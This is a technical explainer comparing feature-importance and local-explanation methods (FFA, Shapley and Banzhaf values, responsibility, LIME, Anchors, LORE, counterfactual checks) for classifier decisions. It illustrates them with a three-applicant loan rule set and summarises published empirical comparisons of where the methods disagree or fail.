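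The table compares the scores for applicant 1 and for the 30-year-old whose loan was approved, treating that bank's four tests as yes/no features.

| Score | Applicant 1: A | Applicant 1: B and C, each | Approved: age and purpose, each | Approved: credit score and balance, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Size-weighted FFA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
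| Shapley value of the guarantee | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Banzhaf value of the guarantee | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| AxFi, plain counts | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the last gives zero to irrelevant features and only to them, but the credit score can still count the same as age, or two, three or five times as much. Relevance determines which features get a score above zero, but not how large the score should be. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) traces such scores to older measures of voting power and leaves open which suits explanations best.

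The differences may be smaller in practice. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, computed six indices from change sets for 1,000 people in an income dataset, using a small decision tree. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions, was above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 pairs of indices, and the lowest average was 0.785.

### Properties that conflict

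Some properties that sound reasonable can't all hold at once. In their 2023 paper, Biradar and colleagues prove this for four requirements on a score computed from sufficient sets:

- the scores add up to 1
- irrelevant features get zero
- a feature's name makes no difference
- a feature's score depends only on the sufficient sets that contain it, and never falls when it gains more of them

Two simple banks illustrate the conflict. The first refuses anyone with a high debt ratio. For a person with a high debt ratio (A) and a missed payment (B), {A} is the only sufficient set, so A must get a score of 1. The second bank refuses anyone with either problem, so {A} and {B} are both sufficient. A still belongs only to the sufficient set {A}, so it must still get 1. B must get 1 for the same reason, which brings the total to 2. The guarantee-based Shapley value keeps the total at 1 by giving each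 feature 1/2, so the debt ratio loses half its score because the second bank also has a rule about missed payments.

Naudot and colleagues describe another conflict. They call a score counterfactual if it always has the same sign as the leave-one-out difference, and is zero when that difference is zero. Of the indices they compare, only leave-one-out always meets this definition. But leave-one-out gives the approved applicant four zeros, which explains nothing, and applicant 2's scores add up to 2. Shapley and Banzhaf values are also counterfactual if every additional feature raises the value, but a guarantee can't meet that condition with two or more features, because its value can rise only once.

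Applicant 1's missed payment shows that the conflict matters in practice. The missed payment is relevant, so a score that respects relevance must be above zero. Changing it alone doesn't reverse the refusal, so a counterfactual score must be zero. The bank has to decide which of these to tell the applicant.

### Inputs that never occur

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that sufficient sets can be longer than necessary because the guarantee also covers inputs that never occur in practice. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can also greatly increase the number of redundant sufficient sets. This is a problem for FFA because it gives redundant sets the same weight as any others.

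Suppose again that everyone with a low income also has a high debt ratio. Applicant 1's sufficient sets are then {C} and {A, B}. The guarantee-based Shapley values for A, B and C change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so income replaces the debt ratio as the most important feature. Cooper and Amgoud remove redundant sets by comparing their coverage, the cases each set explains. Here {C} and {A, C} cover exactly the same people, so {A, C} is redundant.

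### What the scores cost

An FFA above zero means that the feature is relevant, so computing FFA is at least as hard as deciding relevance. Yu and colleagues therefore stop listing sufficient sets after a fixed time and estimate FFA from the sets found so far. Their program searches for change sets and collects sufficient sets along the way, because a direct search for sufficient sets is slow to produce its first results. A zero from an unfinished run doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, since the program may not have found the sets that contain it.

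AxFi needs only the change sets, which is a big advantage for a single tree. In the loan trees that Audemard and colleagues studied, a typical decision had far fewer change sets than sufficient sets. The advantage disappears for ensembles. On a vehicle dataset, Huang and colleagues needed about eight minutes per case for AxFi and seven for size-weighted FFA, while SHAP took a thousandth of a second. The guarantee-based Shapley value is no easier to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that value functions of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the ones they replace.

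Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by checking guarantees against a sample of inputs. Their program, nuSHAP, accepts a set of features if no input in the sample matches the case on those features and gets a different decision. They describe its scores as guaranteed not to mislead, but the guarantee covers only the sample. For example, suppose the sample contains every combination of feature values except those of the two people who differ from applicant 3 in one feature and get the loan. One person's only problem is a high debt ratio, and the other's is a missed payment. {A} and {B, C} then look like the sufficient sets, and applicant 3's income scores 1/6 even though it is irrelevant.

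Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that gives most weight to the top few features and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The average similarity was 0.84 for a dataset with only four features, 0.37 for income data and zero for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of these tests. But a difference between two rankings doesn't alone show which one is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that AxFi and size-weighted FFA also often differ on the top features, although both give zero to all the irrelevant features and no others.

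## Explanations fitted to samples: LIME and Anchors

Someone who can't see a bank's rules can still run its model on made-up applicants and study the decisions. LIME, Anchors and LORE all work this way. They generate variations on a case and run the model on each one. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results, Anchors a single rule, and LORE a small decision tree. This works for any model, but the explanation is fitted only to the sample and can be wrong about cases the sample missed.

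### A weighted sum for one neighbourhood

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Generate many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients as importances.

As *Green LIME* (2025) describes, new values for numerical features come from a normal distribution centred on the case, with a spread estimated from the training data. The loan model has only yes/no features, so this example assumes that the copies include all eight combinations equally often. It also assumes that each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, all copies count equally, and if it is 1/9, a copy with two changes counts 1/81 as much as the original.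 A positive coefficient means that the applicant's own value pushes the prediction towards refusal.

| Applicant | Factor per change | A: debt ratio | B: payment record | C: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

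(Applicant 3's coefficients are the same as applicant 2's with B and C swapped.)

No linear formula can express "B or C". Among people with a high debt ratio, a missed payment changes the decision if income is not low, but makes no difference if income is low. A linear formula has to add the same amount for a missed payment in both situations, so the fitted amount is a compromise. If all samples are weighted equally, the formula gives applicant 2 a score of 0.75 instead of 1, and gives somebody whose only problem is a high debt ratio 0.5 instead of 0. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME does not require the formula to match the model's output even for the case it explains.

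The width of the neighbourhood also affects what the coefficients measure. In the widest neighbourhood, applicant 2's low income, which is necessary for the refusal, has a coefficient of the same size as the irrelevant payment record. Narrowing the neighbourhood makes these two coefficients differ, but it also shrinks the coefficients for applicant 1's missed payment and low income, although changing both would reverse the refusal. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficients approach 1 for every necessary feature and 0 for all others, as in leave-one-out. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important features of a piecewise model, in which different features matter in different regions. Most rule sets are piecewise models.

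### Growing a rule until it is precise enough

The same three researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, later proposed a rule as the explanation in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets, and other cases that meet them nearly always get the same prediction. Precision here is measured on the samples, against the model's own predictions, and coverage is the share of all samples that meet the conditions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the same precision as a general measure of sufficiency.

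The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the case's conditions. It estimates the precision of every candidate from samples, drawing more where it is unclear which candidates are best. It keeps the ten best, extends each by another condition, and repeats. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is, with high confidence, above a threshold, usually 95%.

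When all combinations are equally common, the best single condition for applicant 1, "high debt ratio", reaches only 75% precision. Adding either low income or a missed payment raises precision to 100%. These two rules have equal coverage, so the choice between them is more or less random. Applicants 2 and 3 get the anchors {A, C} and {A, B}, respectively. In this population, every anchor is a sufficient set.

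Suppose that low incomes and missed payments are independent and each affect 80% of applicants. Then 96% of people with a high debt ratio have at least one of the other problems, so "high debt ratio" passes the threshold alone and all three applicants get it as their anchor. This anchor fairly summarizes how the bank treats people with high debt ratios, but applicant 2 couldn't learn from it that a higher income would have secured the loan.

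Raising the threshold helps, but *ReasonX* (2026) found that stricter thresholds also made anchors longer and reduced their coverage. In an extreme case from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age band and job.

### Anchors that contradict each other

In the population where other problems are common, the bank approves an applicant whose only problem is a high debt ratio. This applicant's anchor is "no missed payment and no low income", which predicts approval. But the three refused applicants' anchor, "high debt ratio", also applies to this applicant and predicts refusal. When two anchors with different predictions cover the same possible case, at least one is wrong about it.

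Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely. Siala and colleagues tested this by repeating the original experiments on three datasets, with four kinds of model for each. They generated an anchor for every case in the validation data and checked which pairs of anchors with different predictions could apply to the same input, as they had done with learned rule sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs that could.

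| Model | Reoffending | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |

Most pairs didn't conflict, but every model had some that did, and each had thousands on the income data. Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the underlying model predicts better. The loan data don't fit this well, because logistic regression had the most conflicts there despite having almost the highest accuracy on new cases.

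### A small tree for each case

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, which explains a decision by returning a rule and changes to the case that would reverse the decision. Randomly altered copies of a case may nearly all get the same decision, which makes it hard to see where the decision changes. LORE therefore uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with identical copies of the case, then repeatedly mixes and alters them and keeps the most suitable. One run selects close neighbours with the same decision, and another selects close neighbours with the opposite decision. LORE then trains a decision tree on both groups.

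The rule is the path that the case follows through the tree. To find changes that would reverse the decision, LORE searches the paths that lead to the opposite decision and keeps those on which the case fails the fewest conditions. In one example, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Either an income above 900 or a different job would reverse the decision, and LORE drops two other paths because each requires two changes.

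Even if LORE recovered the loan tree perfectly, its rules would have the same weaknesses as any fired rule quoted as an explanation. Applicant 3's rule, for example, would still include an income condition that makes no difference to the decision. LORE's list of changes that would reverse the decision would also be incomplete. Applicant 1 would learn that a lower debt ratio would reverse the refusal, but not that a clean payment record and a higher income together would do so, because that takes two changes instead of one.

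The tree may also give a different prediction from the model for the case it is supposed to explain, and LORE then explains a decision that the model did not make. The two predictions for that case matched 94.2% of the time on data about reoffending and 92.5% of the time on German credit data.

### Two explanations of the same review

LIME and Anchors both highlight a few words when the input is a text. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested whether the two methods highlight roughly the same words on restaurant, Yelp and film reviews. They used classifiers simple enough that anyone can see which words matter, and ran each method 100 times with its default settings.

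| The review is positive if it contains | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | "good" |
| "not" and "bad", or "good" | all three words, with "good" highest | only "good" |
| "very" and "good" | both words equally | depends on how often "very" occurs |

The second classifier has the same form as the loan rules. If a review contains all three words, its sufficient sets are {good} and {not, bad}, so every word is relevant. Anchors returns the shorter set, {good}, just as it would for a classifier that checks only for "good". LIME lists all three words, but its weights don't show that "not" and "bad" count only as a pair.

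With the third classifier, Anchors includes "very" when the word occurs four times in the review but omits it when it occurs five times, although the word is necessary in both cases. This happens because Anchors hides each occurrence separately with a probability of 1/2, so the rule "good" fails only when every "very" is hidden at once. The chance of this is 1/16 with four occurrences and 1/32 with five, so the rule's precision is 93.75% in the first case, just below the 95% threshold, and 96.9% in the second, above it. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition makes no difference.

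Lopardo and Garreau also tested logistic models, which add up a known contribution from each word. They compared each anchor of N words with the N words that contributed most, and scored the overlap as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Anchors averaged 0.67 on the restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on the film reviews, and LIME did better. This comparison favours LIME because it tests how well a method ranks words by contribution, which an anchor isn't meant to do. The result for "very" is a more serious problem because Anchors fails there by its own standard.

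### Checking the explanations exactly

A solver with a logical description of the model can check an anchor the same way it checks a candidate sufficient set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. One of their small models classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But the model classifies a toad in the same dataset, which also lacks all four, as an amphibian. A sufficient set for the viper has six features, including a tail and no legs.

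They repeated the check for every distinct case in five datasets. LIME requires the user to specify how many features to report, so they set this number to the size of a known sufficient set. The table shows how many explanations failed to guarantee the prediction, and compares the average number of features in an anchor with that in a sufficient set.

| Dataset | LIME: no guarantee | Anchors: no guarantee | Features in anchor | Features in sufficient set |
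|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors failed mostly because its rules were too short. On the German credit data, they contained about a quarter of the features needed for a guarantee.

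LIME does not guarantee that its top features are sufficient for the prediction, so failing this test shows only that readers should not treat them as sufficient. Whether the test is fair to Anchors depends on the definition used. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes the informal definition, that changes to the other features "do not matter", and argues that this can be checked as a guarantee. The formal definition allows 5% exceptions, but a solver rejects an anchor if it finds a single one.

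Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore measured how common the exceptions were. They wrote small neural networks with binary weights as logical formulas and used a program to estimate how many inputs satisfied a formula. For 300 cases from each of three datasets, Anchors reported an average precision of about 99%. The precision calculated from the counts was lower by 13 percentage points on loans, 25 on reoffending and 34 on income. Among inputs that differed from the case in at most half of the features outside the anchor, the gaps were 8, 21 and 20 points.

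Part of this gap arises because the count treats every possible input as equally common, whereas Anchors takes its samples from real records. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to new records, between 93.4% and 99.7% of the resulting predictions were correct, depending on the dataset and model. But *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also ran Anchors on evenly spread samples, and the rules were still neither precise nor short. They often included features that the tree hadn't tested for the case being explained. Such a feature can be relevant, like applicant 1's missed payment, but it is never needed for a guarantee, because the features on the path are already enough.

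Some of the counterexamples that a solver finds could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) learned constraints from the data and ruled out the counterexamples that violated them. With these excluded, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME, and it was above 80% for SHAP when its top features were treated as a sufficient set. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods still included unnecessary features.

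Recent checks of larger models have given similar results to those from 2019. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchors on neural networks that classify images, and let the pixels outside the anchor change only within a fixed range. Even with this limit, the anchors guaranteed the prediction for only 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of photographs of objects and 17% of traffic signs. Anchors took 0.14 seconds per traffic sign, while the new method that guaranteed every explanation took nearly three hours. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, reduce the computation by proving a narrower claim, for example that changing certain pixels by up to a set amount can't turn "Stop" into "60 kph". A bank with a modest set of rules can avoid these long computations, since a solver can usually check an anchor in well under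 a second.

An anchor seems to be a decent summary of what usually happens to people like those in the data, but it is a poor guarantee of the outcome for any one of them.

### Where the errors come from and what to try

Much of the error in these explanations comes from the sampling distribution. *Regional Explanations* notes that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on each other, so its samples can include people who could not exist. For tabular data, Anchors avoids some of this by fixing the rule's conditions and taking the other values together from a real record. It can then miss combinations that are possible but rare in the data, such as a high debt ratio with no other problem. A simple test is to run the explainer once on real records and once on evenly spread combinations of feature values. If the explanations differ, at least one depends on who is in the sample.

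Anchors needs to divide numeric features, such as income, into bands, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that this can create arbitrary thresholds. Suppose applicant 2 earns 28,000, and the explainer uses a band from 25,000 to 40,000. If incomes are evenly spread within it, only a third are under 30,000. Even a rule that lists all three of the applicant's features then has a precision of only 33%, so no anchor exists. Very long rules, or no rule at all, can be a sign of this problem. Anyone who has the model's rules can use their thresholds as the band edges. For other models, *A Sea of Words* (2022) mentions a version of Anchors that chooses intervals to separate the predicted classes, and another method that needs no bands.

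If the neighbourhood has the wrong width, the coefficients change rank or sign when the width changes. Trying several widths takes little computation, and the table for applicants 1 and 2 suggests what to look for. A feature whose coefficient grows towards 1 as the neighbourhood narrows can reverse the decision alone. A feature whose coefficient shrinks may be irrelevant, or it may matter only together with another feature. Changing these features in pairs can help distinguish the two cases.

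Because of random variation, the same case can get different explanations on repeated runs. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) found an average of seven different anchors for the same case in the COMPAS data. Newer results for LIME on images are better. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the rankings of the top ten image regions over ten runs had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this agreement by averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, which is easy to do for any feature list.

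Anchors can change between runs without any of them being false. Applicant 1 could get {A, B} on one run and {A, C} on the next, and both are sufficient sets. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that a method with unstable explanations must be producing some false ones, but this doesn't follow for anchors. Stability doesn't prove accuracy either, since fixing the random seed makes every run identical without making the explanation more accurate. More samples reduce the variation, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists a variant of LIME that estimates how many are needed. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so the bank could run them all.

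## Checking importances by changing the input

Anyone who can run a model can test explanations of its decisions from any method by changing some of the applicant's features, running the model again and comparing the new decision with what the explanation implies. This counterfactual check can quickly expose a false explanation, but people who do it carelessly will also reject true ones.

### The check in four steps

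1. Write down what the explanation implies, in a form that could turn out to be false.
2. Change one feature at a time.
3. Change features together, first in pairs and then in larger groups.
4. Hold the supposedly sufficient features at the applicant's values and vary the rest.

The first step matters because a score such as "Low income: 2/24" is compatible with any result from a single change. Step 2 tests claims like "a higher income would have led to approval", and step 4 tests claims like "the high debt ratio and low income were enough for a refusal". A claim that a feature was irrelevant needs step 3, because the feature might matter only in combination with others.

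The loan model is small enough to try every change:

| Features changed | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (debt ratio) | approval | approval | approval |
| B (payment record) | refusal | refusal | approval |
| C (income) | refusal | approval | refusal |
| B and C | approval | refusal | refusal |
| A with B, C or both | approval | approval | approval |

Stopping after step 2 would be a serious mistake for applicant 1. Neither a clean payment record nor a higher income alone would reverse the refusal, so changing one feature at a time makes both look unimportant. Yet changing both gets the applicant the loan. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because more than one set of causes was enough to produce it. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, criticise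 an earlier benchmark for overlooking such cases. The benchmark counted neither part of the formula "true or true" as relevant, because changing either one leaves the whole true, but they argue that both parts are relevant.

Changing two features at once can also hide the effect of one of them. A higher income alone gets applicant 2 the loan, but a higher income together with a missed payment does not, so testing only the pair would miss the effect of income. The clean payment record is irrelevant to the refusal, but a higher income brings approval only if the record stays clean. For applicant 3, a clean record alone brings approval, but not if the income also drops below 30,000.

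Step 4 confirms {A, C} for applicants 1 and 2 and {A, B} for applicants 1 and 3, because they are still refused whatever value the remaining feature takes. Freeing the held features one at a time, as in the search for a sufficient set, then identifies any that the explanation didn't need.

With 20 yes/no features, there are 190 pairs and about a million groups of any size, which is still a manageable number to test on a set of rules. With 50 features, there are over a quadrillion groups, so a solver that works directly from the rules is a better tool.

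### Reasons the program never looked at

Changing inputs can't always show which of two reasons a program acted on. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice without checking her credit, which is bad. The bank would also have rejected her if she were a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Only changing both gets her the loan, so changing the inputs gives the same result for her gender and credit as for applicant 1's missed payment and low income, even though her credit played no part in the bank's decision.

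Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause stops the other from operating. To detect it, Urbaniak and colleagues hold an intermediate step fixed. Here that step is the credit check, which Alice did not fail because she never had one. If we keep that fact fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan, but changing her credit does not. They conclude that she was refused because of her gender, whereas SHAP tends to give gender and credit about equal importance.

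The same test would count applicant 1's income as a cause of the decision and not the missed payment, simply because the loan tree tests income first. Because the result depends on the order of the program's steps, using the test requires access to them. The test seems right for a complaint about how the bank treated Alice, but her credit matters as much as her gender if the question is what would have produced a different decision.

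### Which changes to try

Changing a number tests a condition only if the new value crosses the rule's threshold. Raising an income from 24,000 to 29,000 leaves "income under 30,000" true, so if the application is still refused, that is no evidence of whether the condition mattered. Someone who has the rules can try one value in each interval between thresholds. Someone without them has to try several values, including some far from the applicant's own.

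Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how much the choice of replacement value matters. They trained a model on loans from the platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 23%. For one refused applicant, they first changed features to the average for all borrowers. Six sets of changes reversed the refusal, including a smaller loan by itself. A higher income helped only when combined with other changes.

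They then changed each feature to the value expected for an otherwise similar approved applicant. The loan amount was already normal for such a person, so it didn't need to change, and raising income alone was now enough to change the prediction. The applicant's income was $9,065 below the average but $32,568 below the expected value. Both results are correct for the values tried, so "changing income alone does nothing" is incomplete unless it includes the new income.

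Some features have to change together. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues reduced the loan by $16,122, they left the monthly instalment unchanged. Such a loan could not exist in their data, because every loan had the same interest rate and length. Lowering the instalment as well would still reverse this refusal, since both changes reduce the estimated risk. In a set of rules, the second change could cancel the first, as a missed payment does for applicant 2.

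Whether the person must be able to make the change depends on what the explanation is for. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack but would not have warned him if he were a woman. That explanation is true but useless to him as advice, so their search lets the user assign a penalty to each change and looks for changes with low penalties first. An auditor who suspects discrimination would want to test the change of sex, even though the man can't make it.

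Whoever runs the check should also state whether it is meant to show what the model would do or what would happen to the person. Suppose applicant 1 earns 24,000 a year, or 2,000 a month, and pays 900 a month towards debts, a ratio of 45%. Changing only the income feature leaves the ratio at 45%, so the model still refuses the loan. But if the applicant got a raise to 31,200, the same payments would be about 35% of income, and the bank would approve the loan. In work on change sets, Biradar and colleagues assume that no feature influences another, partly because the real influences are usually unknown. This assumption is reasonable for describing a model but can lead to bad advice for applicants.

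### What random changes can prove

When there are too many combinations to try them all, a checker can draw some at random. Suppose each draw has a chance p of changing the decision. The chance that n independent draws all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of the n draws changes the decision, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 draws.

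The result of a test on random draws holds only for the distribution that the draws came from. Suppose an explanation implies that a high debt ratio alone guaranteed applicant 1's refusal. To test this, the bank holds the debt ratio fixed and draws the other two features from a population in which 95% have missed a payment and, independently, 95% have a low income. Only one person in 400 has neither problem, so 300 draws have a 47% chance of including no such person. The bank could then correctly conclude that exceptions are rare in this population, but the guarantee is still false because an applicant with neither problem would not be refused. Trying all four combinations of the two features would find this exception.

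### Importance as the number of changes needed

Changes to the input can also define importance. The best-known score of this kind is the degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and blame*. A feature's score is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other features that must change first, without reversing the decision themselves, before changing this feature reverses it. If no such changes exist, the score is zero.

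| Applicant | A: debt ratio | B: payment record | C: income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For yes/no features, this index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest change set that contains the feature. The responsibility index computed from sufficient sets was 1/2 for all three of applicant 1's features, whereas this one is highest for the debt ratio. Because only the size of the smallest change set counts, a feature that belongs to ten pairs scores no higher than a feature that belongs to one.

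If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch before any other single vote can decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives this example but calls the definition naive, and suggests that 1/2ᵏ might sometimes match intuition better. With k = 5, each voter would get 1/32. Bienvenu and colleagues hold that there is no single valid measure of responsibility.

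*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that the definition also needs extending when features have more than two values. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that averages over the values a feature could take, then divides by 1 + k. If the bank records income in ten equally likely bands, seven of them above 30,000, applicant 2's income scores 7/10. The debt ratio, with two equally likely values, scores 1/2, although changing either feature can reverse the refusal.

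### Counting how often a feature changes

Another approach is to generate several altered cases that get the opposite decision. Mothilal and Tan score each feature's importance by the share of these cases in which it differs from the original. The weakness is that an altered case may include changes that weren't needed to reverse the decision.

Suppose a program alters applicant 1's data by removing all three loan problems and an overdraft that no rule mentions. Dividing importance equally among the four changed features gives each 1/4. Shapley values comparing the original and altered applicants are 2/3 for the debt ratio, 1/6 each for the missed payment and low income, and 0 for the overdraft. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that the two methods agree if every altered case contains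 only necessary changes and the Shapley values explain the decision rather than a numerical output.

They also measured how much removing unnecessary changes affects the frequency scores, using 1,000 cases and three datasets about credit and income. The rank correlation between the scores before and after removal ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, so on some data the two rankings were almost unrelated. Unnecessary changes can make an altered case more realistic, but they make a count of changes a poor guide to what the model used.

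Restoring features to their original values can show which changes were necessary to alter the decision. In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi take altered cases near the point where the decision changes. They restore one feature at a time and count how often the original decision returns. If a program has changed applicant 1's payment record and income, restoring either one brings back the refusal, so both features are counted.

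In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino describe a version for numerical predictions that instead changes one feature of the original case. This version can miss features that matter only as a pair. Restoring features can also miss important ones. If the program has changed all three of applicant 1's features, restoring any one of them leaves the approval in place, so none counts as important. Unnecessary changes should therefore be undone first.

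### How often the rankings disagree

Mothilal and Tan tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets. They had a program change only one of these features and asked it for one to eight different versions of each case that would receive the opposite decision. On German credit data, changing a top feature never produced more than half of the requested versions, and often produced less than 30%. On Lending Club data, changing LIME's top feature, usually the lender's own grade for the loan, was almost always enough to reverse the decision when they requested only one version.

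Requiring more cases biases the test against features with few possible values. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so changing it can't produce eight different cases, even if the change always reverses the decision.

When they held one top feature fixed and let the program change the others, it still found nearly every case requested on the income and German credit data. This is weak evidence against LIME and SHAP, since no single feature guarantees the refusal of any of the three loan applicants either. Holding the top features fixed together gave similar results, which is stronger evidence against both methods if a reader takes the listed features to be sufficient for the prediction. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) likewise found that SHAP's lists explained less than equally long lists from a method designed to find sufficient features.

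The methods can also disagree about which kind of information matters most to a model. On hospital data with over 200 features, Mothilal and Tan found that the most important features were triage details according to their counts of changes, the patient's main complaint according to LIME, and demographics according to SHAP.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compared responsibility scores with SHAP on credit data and explained why they disagreed about one feature, the time since the last credit inquiry. It was the most frequent top feature under responsibility but never ranked first under SHAP. Good and bad outcomes were about equally common at each of its values, so learning the value alone hardly moved the average prediction, but changing it could still reverse a decision. On average, only 26.3% of the features that appeared in either method's explanation appeared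 in both.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues used responsibility as the correct answer and measured how far other scores differed from it. They generated random logical formulas, trained a neural network to reproduce each one perfectly, and explained its output for every possible input. The table gives the average distance for formulas with ten features, where 0 means the scores divide importance in the same proportions as responsibility.

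| Method | Formulas with only "and" and "or" | Formulas that also use "not" and "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |

B-ReX is the paper's own method and estimates responsibility directly, so its lead is unsurprising. Integrated Gradients needs a model whose output varies smoothly, which rules do not provide. The distances also reflect differences in how importance is defined, as well as errors. For applicant 1, responsibility divides importance into shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Exact Shapley values give about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, and would count as wrong here even though they are calculated correctly. The wider gap in the second column is more informative, because it suggests that Shapley values are a worse guide to responsibility when a feature can push the output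 either way.

### What a mismatch means

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give small examples in which an importance score and a counterfactual check conflict. In the first, a system acts if the score

x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃

is at least 1, and all three features equal 1. The score is 22, of which SHAP credits 10 to the third feature and 6 to each of the others. But the third feature can never affect the decision. If either of the others is 1, the score is high enough already, and if both are 0, the score is 0.

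In another example, the system acts if all three features are 1, or if exactly one of the first two is 1 and the third is 0. When all three are 1, changing only the third reverses the decision. Yet the third feature's Shapley value is zero, even when calculated for the decision itself, because its effects cancel across the different orders in which features can be added.

The third conflict comes from real data about a charity that mails requests for donations. One model predicts whether a household will give, another predicts how much, and the system multiplies the two predictions to choose whom to mail. For one household, the average size of its past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicts the amount. Yet all six sets of changes that would have stopped the mailing included that feature.

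| Mismatch | Example | It answers a different question if | The explanation is unfaithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| High importance, no effect | The third feature gets 10 of 22 points but can't change the decision | the scores explain the numerical score | the bank offers them as reasons for the decision |
| Low importance, decisive effect | A feature scores zero, but changing it alone reverses the decision | the score is an average over many combinations | the bank takes zero to mean "this made no difference" |
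| Wrong sign | Past gifts count against a large donation but help to trigger the mailing | the score concerns the predicted amount | the charity presents the sign as the feature's effect on this mailing |

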